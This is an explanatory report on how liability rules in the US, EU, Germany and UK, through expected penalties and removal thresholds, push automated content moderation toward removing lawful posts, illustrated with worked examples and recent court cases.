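# How liability rules push automated content moderation toward removing lawful material

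## How automated moderation decides what to remove, and what counts as an error

Automated content moderation uses software to find posts that break the law or a platform's own rules, and to remove them, hide them or pass them to a human reviewer. A platform here means any online service that hosts, links to or carries material from its users, such as a social network, video site, forum or search engine. Its rules, set out in its terms of service, commonly forbid much that the law allows.

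Automated moderation is older than the current interest in AI. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026), a short history for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, starts with spam filters, lists of banned words and tools for recognising known child abuse images. In 2017 Facebook announced that it had begun using AI to identify and remove violent extremist posts. A year later Mark Zuckerberg told US senators that, of the Islamic State and al-Qaeda material Facebook took down, AI flagged 99% before any person saw it. When the pandemic abruptly cut the number of human moderators at work, platforms began to rely far more heavily on software, and they have not gone back. According to TikTok's own filing, as reported in *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (Drecksler, 2026), the company removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in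 the first half of 2026, and no person reviewed 94.1% of those removals.

At that volume, moderation software wrongly removes some posts and misses others that should be removed. Many laws penalize platforms for the posts they miss but impose almost no penalty for wrongful removals, which gives platforms a reason to err toward removal.

### One post's way through the system

Suppose a user posts a video they filmed at a street protest against a town's mayor. A pop song is playing from a loudspeaker, and the caption calls the mayor a greedy pig. Platforms run different checks in different orders, but the video will go through roughly the following steps.

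Software first compares the upload with files the platform already knows are forbidden. Meta's explainer *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes systems that act on a new post when it matches, or nearly matches, an earlier post that broke the rules. The protest video is new, so it doesn't match any of the known files.

The post then goes to a classifier, a program that returns a number, usually an estimate of the probability that the post breaks a particular rule. For example, the post's video might get 4% for graphic violence and its caption 72% for abusive language.

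At Meta, one system makes the prediction and a separate one determines whether to delete the post, demote it (show it to fewer people) or send it to a human reviewer. The simplest version of that second system compares the prediction score with two cut-offs. In an example from Codemia's teaching page *Content Moderation and Safety*, the software removes anything scoring above 0.95 (the removal threshold), leaves up anything below 0.30, and queues the rest for a person. These figures are illustrative, and real ones are hard to find. Platforms have often refused to give details of their automation, according to Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation*.

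The caption scores 72%, so it goes to a queue where a reviewer checks it against the platform's rules. If the platform had set its removal threshold at 70%, it would have removed the post without human review.

The user can then appeal, first to the platform and in some places to an outside body. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on platforms, users had contested 165 million moderation decisions by February 2026 and won about 30% of those disputes through the platforms' own procedures, according to *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026). The 30% is not an error rate for all moderation decisions, because the users who appeal are those who think they have a case.

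### Four kinds of detection

Hash matching is the oldest method still in heavy use. The Markup's *Automated Content Moderation* (2025) describes a hash as a short string of letters and numbers that software computes from a post to represent the whole post. Comparing short strings is quick, so a platform can check every upload against a very long list of hashes. An ordinary hash changes completely if one pixel changes, so for images platforms use looser hashes that stay similar when somebody crops or recompresses the picture.

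Matching images too loosely can remove accurate posts, as Meta shows with three examples. The first is a misleading headline about public health, and the second is a screenshot of it with a computer's menu bar along the top. The third looks almost identical, but two small changes of wording have made the headline true. A system loose enough to catch the screenshot may also remove the true headline, while making it strict enough to avoid that error may cause it to miss the screenshot. Meta says the risk of matching too loosely is that the technology "will remove millions of non-violating posts".

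Fingerprinting applies the same idea to audio and video, so software can recognise a few seconds of a song in the background of somebody's video. The best-known system is Content ID at YouTube, where automated detection produced over 99% of copyright claims in the second half of 2023. A claim does not always lead to removal. According to YouTube's *Learn about Content ID claims*, music rightsholders most often choose "monetize", which means they take the advertising income and leave the video up. The protest video would probably stay up after this check. But a match shows only that the song is present, not whether the law permits that use of it, for instance as a quotation or parody.

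Matching finds copies. To judge a post that nobody has seen before, a platform needs a trained classifier or a language model.

To train a classifier, a platform turns its policy into guidelines, people label example posts by those guidelines, and the software learns to reproduce the labels. If the policy changes, people may have to label a new set of posts. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can instead take the written policy as input. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a prompt that combines an instruction, the policy and the post. The model returns a verdict, a probability and its written reasoning. The paper's sample prompt also includes the account's biography, country, follower count and recent posts, so the same caption could in principle get different verdicts when posted by different accounts.

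When a language model applies a written policy, changing the rule means editing the text. *Case as Judge* (2026) warns that minor changes in a policy's wording or presentation can alter the decision on the same post. A model that gives only a yes or no still has a removal threshold, but the wording of the prompt partly sets it. For example, an instruction to remove whenever in doubt sets a low threshold without specifying a number.

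All four methods are in use in 2026, but it is less clear how widely language models are used. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) says they are "not yet widely independently deployed" and attributes this to cost, bias and weaker results outside English. Meta, however, had replaced half of its human review requests with language models by June 2026 and planned to replace nine in ten for some types of content by the end of the year, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta promised to switch only where the new systems had consistently beaten the old ones in testing, and to keep people in charge of the hardest decisions.

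Whether the switch has reduced wrongful removals is disputed. Meta says its new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10% more violations. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that employees told the Guardian the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts that should have stayed. Both accounts could be true, because average accuracy can improve while moderation of satire in a smaller language gets worse. *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, lists protection against wrongful removal among the possible benefits of language models, and trouble with sarcasm, humour and coded language among the known risks.

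### Counting the errors

A false positive is a lawful and permitted post that the platform removes. A false negative is an unlawful or forbidden post that it leaves up. Two ratios summarise these errors. Precision is the share of removed posts that broke a rule, and recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the platform removed.

A classifier is well calibrated if the probabilities it assigns match how often posts break the rule. For example, about 70% of posts scored at 70% break the rule.

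In an invented example, 200 of 10,000 posts break a rule. A perfectly calibrated classifier scores 100 posts at 90%, 100 at 70%, 100 at 30%, and the remaining 9,700 at about 0.1%, so those groups contain 90, 70, 30 and 10 rule-breaking posts. For simplicity, the platform has no human reviewers and removes every post that scores above its threshold.

| Removal threshold | Rule-breaking, removed | Permitted, removed (false positives) | Rule-breaking, left up (false negatives) | Permitted, left up | Precision | Recall |
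|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90 | 10 | 110 | 9,790 | 90% | 45% |
| 50% | 160 | 40 | 40 | 9,760 | 80% | 80% |
| 20% | 190 | 110 | 10 | 9,690 | 63% | 95% |

The classifier is the same in every row. Lowering the threshold from 50% to 20% removes 30 more rule-breaking posts, but also 70 more permitted ones. With a given classifier, a platform can only trade one error for the other. To reduce both errors, it needs a classifier that better separates the two kinds of post, or people to check the doubtful ones.

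Calibration also doesn't prevent the wrongful removals in the bottom row. The classifier gave those last 100 posts a 30% chance of breaking the rule, and 30 of them did. The platform removed all 100, including the 70 that complied. A calibrated score gives the probability that a post breaks the rule, but how high that probability must be for removal depends on how much each kind of error harms whoever sets the threshold, and the law can change that.

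Bad calibration can also cause wrongful removals, even without legal pressure. In Codemia's exercise, raw scores between 0.50 and 0.70 are about 0.26 too high, so only about a third of posts scored 0.60 would break the rule. A platform that treated these scores as accurate probabilities would remove more posts than it intended.

The error rate also depends on the denominator. In the middle row, the platform wrongly removes 40 of 10,000 posts, which is 0.4% of posts but one in five removals. Meta publishes both kinds of figure. Its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put wrongful removals in one quarter of 2025 at less than 0.1% of everything posted. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives precision of around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026, which means that roughly one in eleven enforcement actions on Facebook was a mistake. The first figure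 is so low mostly because the great majority of posts were never candidates for removal.

Precision is easier to measure than recall. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes how reviewers relabel a sample of the posts that the company acted on. Measuring recall requires checking posts that the platform left up. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) did this for some posts on Bluesky, a social network. Human annotators examined posts similar in meaning to ones that Bluesky had moderated, and judged nearly 35% of them to be unsafe posts that the platform had missed. The share among all Bluesky posts would presumably be far lower, because the examined posts were chosen for their similarity to moderated ones.

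### Three meanings of over-removal

Suppose the law allows people to call politicians greedy pigs, but the platform's rules forbid comparing anyone to an animal. If the platform removes the post about the mayor, is that over-removal?

Removing a lawful post that a platform's own rules forbid is over-removal if the term means taking down lawful posts. If it means taking down posts that the rules allow, the removal is accurate. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) counts as errors only removals of content that complied with the company's own standards, so it would not count this removal.

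"Over-removal" can also mean removing more lawful material than a fair weighing of both kinds of error would justify. This sense is harder to pin down, but it matters most for judging a liability rule, and this report uses it from here on. Whether the mayor's case counts as over-removal in this sense depends on how much the insult hurts, how much the protester's freedom to make it matters, and how much harmless mockery a platform removes when it enforces such a rule by machine. Some wrongful removals may be justified. If the top row of the table described child abuse images, many people would accept 10 wrongful removals to get 90 correct ones. Each of the 10 would still be a false positive, and a serious one for the person accused.

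Most of the available data concern platforms' own rules, which makes it hard to study whether liability leads to the removal of lawful speech. Deciding whether a post is illegal takes legal judgement, and few kinds of content are clearly illegal on their face, as AEI's *The Use of AI in Online Content Moderation* points out. Meta reports separately on content that breaks a local law but not its own standards, and it restricted over 27 million items on that ground in the second half of 2025. That figure does not capture any influence the law has on the standards themselves. A platform that fears liability can write a broader rule. Removals of lawful posts under that rule then count as correct enforcement, and the platform's precision may even go up.

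### The claim and its tests

The claim at issue is that when the law penalizes platforms for leaving up unlawful posts, but penalizes them little or not at all for removing lawful ones, it causes them to remove more lawful material than they would if it penalized both errors.

Wrongful removals alone do not establish this, because every row of the table includes some. A rise in their number does not establish it either. Meta notes that false positives increase with the volume of enforcement even when precision stays the same. They can also increase for reasons unrelated to law or policy, as when a bug briefly more than doubled the number at Meta in late 2025.

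Better evidence would come from comparing removals before and after a change in the law. If liability leads platforms to remove lawful material, a higher penalty for leaving material up should increase the share of removed posts that are lawful on the platforms and subjects the law covers, but not on comparable ones it doesn't cover. Platforms should also be more likely to give in to baseless legal complaints when resisting them is risky, and wrongful removals should fall where the law starts to penalize them.

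The claim that liability rules cause platforms to remove lawful posts would be weaker if those removals stayed flat after a change in the rules, or if platforms facing no liability removed just as much. Advertisers, public pressure, platforms' own rules or bad software would then be likelier causes. A large number of false negatives, like those on Bluesky, is weaker evidence against the claim than it may seem, because a platform with a poor classifier can set its threshold very low, remove many lawful posts, and still miss much of what it was looking for.

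## What the law charges for leaving material up

A liability rule sets what a platform may have to pay for a false negative (unlawful material it leaves up), what must happen before it owes anything, and how courts or regulators count the failures. The liability asymmetry is the gap between that potential payment and the much smaller one for a false positive (lawful material it removes).

A platform's liability for leaving material up depends heavily on the type of material and the country. In the United States, a song in the background of a protest video could in principle cost a platform up to $150,000 in damages, while an insult in the caption would cost it nothing. In Germany the insult might be a crime, and from 2018 to 2024 a large platform that routinely mishandled complaints about such posts risked a fine of up to €50 million.

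### Copyright in the United States

A copyright owner who wins in a US court can ask for statutory damages, which are set by law and require no proof of loss. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) gives the range as $750 to $30,000 for each work infringed, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful.

The person who uploads the work is the direct infringer. A platform pays only if a court also holds it responsible, which internet companies had good reason to fear in the 1990s. Congress responded in 1998 with the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, whose section 512 offers several safe harbors. Law professor Tyler Ochoa (2026) sets out the conditions for platforms that host material in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*. The host must not know that a particular item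 infringes, or be aware of facts that make the infringement apparent. Once it does know, or a copyright owner notifies it, it must remove the item "expeditiously", though the statute doesn't specify a number of hours. It must not profit directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control. It also needs a working policy for closing the accounts of repeat infringers.

Section 512 does not require a host to monitor uploads. Courts have read its knowledge conditions to require knowledge of specific items, because a looser reading would in effect force hosts to search for infringing material. YouTube's Content ID therefore does more than section 512 requires.

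Suppose a record label sends a notice about the protest video. The host may suspect that a few seconds of background music count as fair use, the US exception for uses such as comment and parody. If it removes the video anyway, section 512 protects it from claims over a good-faith removal, so long as it tells the uploader and honours any counter-notice. If it leaves the video up and a court later disagrees about fair use, it loses section 512's protection for that video. Ignoring the notice is not an offence in itself, and the label would still have to prove its case. But by keeping that one video up, the host would take a small risk of owing a very large sum.

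### Cox v. Sony

The largest recent test of these sums involved Cox Communications, an internet access provider with about six million subscribers. Cox hosts none of the files its subscribers share, so notice and takedown does not apply to it. Its safe harbor depends instead on cutting off repeat infringers. A false positive means disconnecting a household or a café because somebody on its network shared a song, or because the notice was wrong.

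Over about two years, a firm working for Sony and other music companies sent Cox 163,148 notices that identified connections used for file-sharing. Cox responded to notices with escalating warnings and suspensions, and could terminate a subscriber's service after 13 notices. In that period it terminated 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox argued that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement identified. In an earlier case, an appeals court had ruled that Cox could not use the safe harbor because it had not reasonably implemented its policy on repeat infringers.

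The jury found wilful infringement of 10,017 works and awarded $1 billion, or just under $100,000 per work. Damages for the same works would have been about $7.5 million at the statutory minimum and about $1.5 billion at the maximum. A company estimating its damages in advance would have faced a maximum 200 times the minimum.

An appeals court set the award aside in 2024 but upheld one of the two grounds of liability, contributory infringement. On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court rejected that ground too. In *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al* (2026), Justice Thomas wrote for seven justices that a provider is liable for contributory infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing that the provider induced people to infringe or offered a service tailored to infringement. Continuing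 to serve customers it knows are infringing is not enough. Sony objected that this left the safe harbor with nothing to protect providers from, and Thomas answered that the 1998 Act created defences and no new liability.

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win because the music companies could not show that it meant to help anyone infringe, but she objected to the broader rule. As she described it, Congress had offered providers a safe harbor from liability if they took reasonable steps against infringement, and a provider with no liability to fear has no reason to take those steps. It could knowingly sell a connection to a customer whom a more scrupulous rival had cut off for piracy. Cox's own lawyer conceded at the hearing that the safe harbor would have no effect under the rule Cox wanted. Sotomayor's concern is too little removal rather than too much,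 because providers that face no liability for the infringement they miss may stop looking for it.

Commentators disagree about whether hosts will relax as well. CircleID's *No Safe Harbor* argues that providers now need to put little effort into qualifying for the safe harbor, because a company is already protected if it avoids encouraging infringement. Ochoa expects hosts to keep following notice and takedown, and his argument is stronger because the ruling concerns only contributory liability. A host stores the files on its own servers, so a court might hold it directly liable, or vicariously liable if it profits from infringement that it could stop. Neither kind of liability requires knowledge or intent, and the safe harbor covers both. Cox had already escaped vicarious liability on appeal because it charged its subscribers a flat fee whatever they did online.

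The early signs of change come from courts and reveal little about how providers are behaving. In April the Supreme Court threw out a similar judgment against another access provider, Grande, and told the lower court to reconsider. Ochoa notes that one court has already found grounds for not applying *Cox*. Two weeks after *Cox*, the Congressional Research Service treated whether providers would stop complying as a question for Congress to investigate. Cooley's *Supreme Court Confirms Limits on Contributory Liability for Copyright Infringement* advised service providers to keep reasonable policies in place. If liability is what drives enforcement, *Cox* should lead access providers to disconnect fewer people, while takedowns by hosts should change much less.

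### Most other claims in the United States

Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, platforms owe no damages for leaving users' posts up in defamation and most other civil cases, because courts may not treat a platform as the publisher or speaker of what its users post. A second provision protects platforms that in good faith restrict material they find objectionable, even if the Constitution protects that material. The mayor can sue the protester over "greedy pig" but not the platform, and the protester is unlikely to win a suit against the platform for deleting the post.

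An appeals court explained the purpose of this immunity in 1997, in *Zeran v. America Online*. An anonymous user had posted advertisements for T-shirts mocking the victims of the Oklahoma City bombing, with Kenneth Zeran's telephone number attached. Zeran complained to AOL, the posts kept appearing, and he sued. The court held that AOL was immune even though he had complained. It reasoned that if a complaint could make providers liable for leaving a post up, but they faced no liability for removing it, they would tend to remove whatever anyone complained about, defamatory or not.

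Section 230 removes the asymmetry by shielding platforms from liability for leaving defamatory posts up, without adding a penalty for removing lawful ones. This shield left Zeran without a remedy against AOL. It also makes US defamation law an unlikely cause when a platform deletes lawful insults aimed at American politicians. The platform's advertisers or its own rules are more likely causes.

The immunity has exceptions, including federal criminal law, intellectual property and, since 2018, some claims about sex trafficking. Its limits are also unsettled, because the Supreme Court declined in 2023 to decide whether it covers algorithmic recommendations (Johnson, 2026, *European Courts Set a Dangerous Precedent for Platform Liability*). Some of the largest recent cases concern platform design. In August 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million for creating a "public nuisance"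 that harmed children's mental health (Chabba, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay $567 million over harm to children*). An award like that isn't tied to any particular post, so it is hard to say whether it would raise or lower a removal threshold.

### Forty-eight hours for intimate images

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025, sets high penalties for one narrow kind of false negative, the failure to remove intimate images shared without the consent of the person shown, including fakes made with AI. Once a platform receives a valid request, it has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. A guide for businesses from the FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, lists a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation. That is the maximum, but under the agency's general statute each day of a continuing failure can count as a separate violation.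 A platform that is ten days late in removing one image could owe more than half a million dollars.

The Act shields a platform that removes an image in good faith, even if the image turns out to be lawful, but not one that refuses in good faith to remove it. The platform still has some room to refuse, because the Act penalises only a failure to "reasonably comply", and a valid request must carry a signature and a statement that the person did not consent. But a moderator usually cannot tell from an image whether the person consented, since a scene that an adult performer chose to publish may look much the same as one that a former partner leaked. The Act gives the uploader no counter-notice and sets no penalty of its own for a false request.

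The FTC's guide suggests that platforms use hashes to stop a removed image from reappearing, and that they share those hashes with services that help other platforms block it too. This greatly helps real victims, but if the original request was false, it could also spread one wrongful removal across several platforms.

Enforcement began on 19 May 2026. The FTC (2026) opened a complaints website that day and announced no action against any platform. The agency invites reports of platforms that are slow to remove images or have no process for requests, but not reports from people whose lawful pictures have been removed. It will therefore probably learn far more about failures to remove images than about mistaken removals. The Act also requires no public statistics on requests, so misuse is hard for outsiders to measure. These gaps don't make a short deadline unreasonable, since the harm to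 a victim grows while the image circulates, but they mean that the removal of lawful material could go unnoticed.

### European fines for failing systems

The complaint rules in Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) applied from January 2018 to social networks with more than two million registered users in Germany. They covered posts that broke any of a list of criminal laws, including the law against insult. After a complaint, a network had 24 hours to remove "manifestly unlawful" material and generally seven days to deal with other reported posts. It could take longer if the decision depended on disputed facts or if it referred the case to a recognised self-regulatory body.

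The maximum fine under NetzDG was €50 million, and that figure dominated the debate over the law. The fine was for failing to maintain a proper complaints procedure, and a single wrong decision about a post was not supposed to lead to one. If the authority wanted to treat a post that a network had kept up as illegal, it first had to get a court to confirm that it was. The law set no fine for removing too much. The EU's Digital Services Act displaced most of NetzDG in 2024.

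The EU's regulation on terrorist content, in force since 2022, sets the shortest deadline of all, requiring platforms to comply within one hour of a national authority sending a removal order. Because the authority makes the order, the platform does not have to decide on its own whether the post is illegal. Platforms normally get information about the procedure at least 12 hours before their first order. EU countries set the penalties, but must allow fines of up to 4% of worldwide annual turnover for systematic or persistent failure to obey orders.

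Under the Digital Services Act, regulators can fine a company up to 6% of its turnover. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, that is €600 million, twelve times the NetzDG maximum. The fines are for breaching the Act's duties, such as the duty to handle notices carefully, and a single illegal post is not by itself a breach. Some of those duties protect uploaders, so a regulator could in principle also fine a platform for how it removes material.

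### When a European platform loses its exemption

Platforms can face claims from people harmed by a post as well as fines from regulators. A European host is not liable to those people for a user's illegal post if it did not know about the post and removes it expeditiously on finding out. This exemption covers illegal posts that moderation misses before the host has notice of them. Several recent rulings could change that, which matters especially for automated moderation because a platform that is liable from the moment of upload has to rely on software that can judge posts before anybody complains.

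In December 2025, the EU Court of Justice held that hosts cannot use their exemption from liability against claims under data protection law, as Heuking's *CJEU denies hosting safe harbour for GDPR infringements* (2026) explains. The case concerned an advertisement containing a woman's personal data, which somebody had placed on a Romanian marketplace run by Russmedia. According to Mondaq's *CJEU's Russmedia decision expands platform controller duties under GDPR*, Russmedia took the advertisement down about an hour after she complained, which would satisfy nearly any notice-and-takedown law, but other sites had already copied it.

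In June 2026 the same court went further, in joined cases about age checks on pornographic sites and a driving app that relayed users' warnings of police checks. It held that a service controls its users' information, and so loses the exemption, if its algorithm determines "under what conditions, how and in which order of priority" others receive it. That wording, quoted in EFF's *New EU Court of Justice Ruling on Platform Liability* (2026), could describe almost any social media feed. A month later, according to Newman's *Google's commercial partnership review may void YouTube liability shield, ECJ says* (2026), the court held that Google may lose the exemption for a YouTube channel that it reviewed before entering a commercial partnership with the channel's creator.

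Lawyers disagree about how far the June ruling reaches. Church (2026), in *The end of the hosting defence as we know it*, thinks a platform might now lose its hosting exemption for using any automatic recommender or moderation system. Matheson's *CJEU clarifies the limits of the hosting safe harbour for online platforms* reads the ruling more narrowly. On its reading, platforms that merely categorise and index material keep the exemption, and the court cited, without overturning, an earlier decision that let YouTube keep it while recommending videos. The ruling interprets the older e-Commerce Directive, whose relevant rules the Digital Services Act has replaced with similar ones. The Act adds a provision that platforms do not lose the exemption merely because they look for illegal content in good faith.

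The narrower reading seems easier to reconcile with the earlier case, but on 16 September 2026 the Frankfurt Regional Court adopted the broad one and held Meta liable for fake investment advertisements that used the name and face of a well-known founder of a finance website. Nicolas (2026), in *Meta haftet für Fake-Werbung auf Facebook und Instagram*, reports that the claimants had sent Meta almost 260 reports in August 2024 alone, that removal took up to 62 days, and that matching advertisements kept reappearing. Meta argued that it had not known of individual illegal advertisements. The court replied that Meta actively orders what people see, unlike a service that sorts posts by date. Meta can still appeal.

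Those facts are evidence against the idea that platforms always remove too much. Even under the old knowledge rule, Meta might well have lost its exemption for the reported advertisements, because the reports were so specific. The new reasoning changes the result for advertisements that nobody has reported.

Losing the exemption does not by itself make a platform liable. As Church points out, a claimant must still show that national law makes the platform responsible, for instance as a publisher, and the answer may differ from country to country. Church warns that platforms held responsible for everything users post would have to accept serious risk or use aggressive automated moderation, "with the risk of overkill". Johnson instead expects the rulings to discourage ranking algorithms, and a platform that went back to a chronological feed might recover its exemption without removing more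 posts. Both predictions are based on incentives, and neither is yet supported by data on removals.

In another German case that bears directly on matching software, the Green politician Renate Künast sued Meta over a false quotation. *Federal Supreme Court suspends proceedings on social networks' liability for memes* (Etteldorf, 2025) describes the issue as a platform's liability for posts identical or similar to one that a court has already declared illegal. Germany's highest civil court waited for the *Russmedia* ruling and then, in October 2026, referred its own questions to the EU court, according to *Künast-Klage gegen Meta* (Nicolaus, 2026). Software can find exact copies with few errors, but a duty to find similar posts would require looser matching, which also catches lawful posts.

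Once a court has ordered the removal of particular posts, the penalty for delay is more concrete. A German court fined Meta €100,000 for taking more than two weeks to obey an order to remove posts falsely calling a soldier a war criminal (Lauwereys, 2026, *Meta fined €100,000 in Germany for delay removing war criminal claims*). A court had already decided that the posts were unlawful, so the fine gave Meta no reason to delete anything lawful.

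### The United Kingdom, and three kinds of ceiling

The UK's Online Safety Act also focuses on platforms' systems. Platforms must assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate measures against it and remove it swiftly once they know of it. Ofcom, the regulator, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Platforms must treat a post as illegal if they have "reasonable grounds to infer" that it is, a much lower standard than a criminal court would need. They must also have particular regard to freedom of expression. RPC's *The hosting defence* suggests that, in private claims, British courts might follow the EU court's 2026 rulings on the exemption, although those rulings no longer bind them.

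The caps in these laws apply to different things, so the figures are not directly comparable. US copyright law caps the award at $150,000 per work, and the total grows with the number of works, which is how Cox came to owe $1 billion. The TAKE IT DOWN Act caps the penalty at $53,088 per violation, also with no limit on the total. NetzDG capped the whole fine at €50 million.

A platform that wrongly leaves up 1,000 items owes between $750,000 and $150 million if each is a different copyrighted work and a court holds the platform liable. If each is an intimate image and counts as one violation, it owes up to about $53 million. Under NetzDG it would have owed at most €50 million, whether it left up 1,000 posts or 100,000, and nothing if its procedures were sound. Once a fine reaches its ceiling, further failures don't increase it, which affects where a platform has reason to set its removal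 threshold.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Size of penalty | Unit | Cap | Protection for mistaken removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US copyright law, section 512 | Notice or knowledge, then a successful claim | "Expeditiously" | $750 to $30,000; up to $150,000 if wilful | Per work | On each award; none on the total | Immunity if in good faith, subject to counter-notice |
| Section 230 (most other US civil claims) | None | None | None | None | Not applicable | Broad immunity |
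| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Valid request | 48 hours | Up to $53,088 | Per violation | On each violation; none on the total | Immunity if in good faith |
| NetzDG (2018 to 2024) | Complaint | 24 hours if manifestly unlawful; generally 7 days otherwise | Up to €50 million | Systemic failure | On the total fine | No immunity, but no fine for removing too much |
| EU terrorist content regulation | Order from an authority | 1 hour | Set nationally; up to 4% of worldwide turnover for the worst cases | Systematic or persistent failure, for the top rate | On the total fine | No express immunity; uploader can challenge the order |
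| Digital Services Act | Breach of the platform's duties | No fixed number of hours | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover | Breach of duties, not each post | On the total fine | No general immunity; platform must give reasons and hear complaints |
| UK Online Safety Act | Breach of the platform's duties | "Swiftly" | Up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater | Breach of duties, not each post | On the total fine | No general immunity; platform must have regard to free expression |

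## How expected penalties set the removal threshold

Platforms rarely pay the maximum penalties described above, and they pay nothing for most of the unlawful posts they leave up. The removal threshold therefore depends on the expected penalty, which is the size of a penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If a platform pays $53,088 once for every 2,800 unlawful posts it leaves up, its expected penalty is about $19 per post. That can be enough to make it remove more lawful posts than unlawful ones.

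### The formula

Suppose a classifier gives a post a probability p of being unlawful. Let L be the expected penalty for leaving an unlawful post up, and B the harm to the platform from removing a lawful one, such as lost advertising income or an annoyed user.

If the platform leaves the post up, it pays L only if the post is unlawful, so its expected cost is p × L. If it removes the post, it pays B only if the post is lawful, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × B. Removing is cheaper when

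p × L > (1 − p) × B

Adding p × B to both sides gives p × (B + L) > B, so the platform saves money by removing every post for which

p > B / (B + L)

The right-hand side is the removal threshold. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived a general version for any decision with two kinds of error. In one of his examples, a bank refuses a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because approving a fraudulent one would cost much more. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) gives a simple case in which a false negative is three times as bad as a false positive, so the threshold is 1/4. By contrast, a spam filter should have a threshold well above one half because, as Feng, Zhou and Tong (2020) note in *Imbalanced classification*, losing a real email is much worse than letting some spam through.

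The threshold depends only on the ratio of L to B, so a small penalty can have a large effect on a platform that loses almost nothing by deleting a post. If B were zero, the threshold would be zero, and a platform would minimize its losses by removing everything. Platforms don't do that, so they must lose something when they remove lawful posts, even where the law doesn't penalize removal.

A low threshold is sometimes justified. If an unlawful post does 19 times as much harm as the removal of a lawful one, the right threshold is 5%. Over-removal begins when the ratio of L to B exceeds the ratio of the harm from an unlawful post to the harm from a wrongful removal.

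The simple formula assumes that correct decisions cost nothing. Elkan's full version allows for such costs, which matter when somebody complains about a lawful post. A platform that keeps the post may have to answer the complaint, and perhaps pay lawyers to win the case. Those costs reduce the advantage of keeping it. If defending a lawful post costs more than deleting it, the cheapest policy is to delete every post that draws a complaint, however weak.

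### A worked example

Suppose a platform receives 100,000 posts, and a perfectly calibrated classifier sorts them into five groups. The platform has no human reviewers, and B is $1.

| Probability of being unlawful | Posts | Unlawful | Lawful | Platform removes the group if L is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4,000 | 3,800 | 200 | $0.05 |
| 60% | 6,000 | 3,600 | 2,400 | $0.67 |
| 30% | 10,000 | 3,000 | 7,000 | $2.33 |
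| 10% | 20,000 | 2,000 | 18,000 | $9 |
| 2% | 60,000 | 1,200 | 58,800 | $49 |

If L is also $1, the threshold is 50%. The platform removes the top two groups, a total of 10,000 posts, of which 2,600 are lawful. It leaves up 6,200 unlawful posts.

If L rises to $19, the threshold falls to 5%. The platform then removes 40,000 posts, of which 27,600 are lawful, and leaves up 1,200 unlawful ones. Precision falls from 74% to 31%.

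Lowering the threshold from 50% to 5% reduces the platform's expected losses by $70,000. At 50%, it would expect to pay $117,800 in penalties and lose $2,600 through wrongful removals. At 5%, it expects to pay $22,800 in penalties and lose $27,600 through wrongful removals. To get this saving, the platform removes another 5,000 unlawful posts and 25,000 lawful ones.

The last column of the table shows that removals change in steps, with any L between $9 and $49 leading to the same removals. Real scores are spread more evenly, but a higher fine will still change little wherever few posts have scores near the threshold. A study that finds no change in removals after a fine goes up therefore does not necessarily show that platforms ignore fines.

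Real classifiers also perform worse than the invented one. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label 540,000 tweets from one day in September 2022 according to Twitter's rules on hate speech, and then tested classifiers on them. No threshold gave both high precision and high recall in any of the eight languages. On average, only 0.29% of tweets were hateful, and a platform would have to remove the 3.2% of tweets with the highest scores to catch about half of the hateful ones. At those averages, about 95% of the tweets it removed would be permitted under Twitter's rules.

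### Uncertain penalties and safe harbors

The chance of one in 2,800 is invented, and real chances are hard to estimate. Becca Branum, who leads work on free expression at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, said in CyberScoop's *Here's how the FTC plans to enforce the Take It Down Act* that if you ask a lawyer whether keeping any given post up is worth $53,000, the answer will always be to take it down. If the penalty were certain, she would be right about nearly every post, because the threshold would be about 0.002%. A lawyer who put the chance at one in 2,800 would weigh an expected penalty of $19 against $1, and would still advise removing anything with more than a 5% chance of being unlawful.

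Little enforcement has taken place so far, so a platform's chance of being penalized is hard to estimate. The FTC has sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, which create fake nude images from ordinary photographs, saying the companies appeared to have no process for removal requests. These letters are weak evidence of the risk to a platform that has such a process but misjudges one request.

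The size of the penalty is uncertain too. The law firm Reed Smith, in *Covered platforms are you ready to take it down*, points out that it depends on how the FTC counts violations, and that the FTC might conceivably count one each time somebody sees an image. An image seen 1,000 times could then cost the platform $53 million. Even a small chance of such a reading can account for most of the expected penalty. Suppose a platform's lawyers think there is a 90% chance that L is $1 and a 10% chance that it is $181. The average is $19, so the platform sets its threshold at 5%, even though L is probably $1, which would justify a threshold of 50%.

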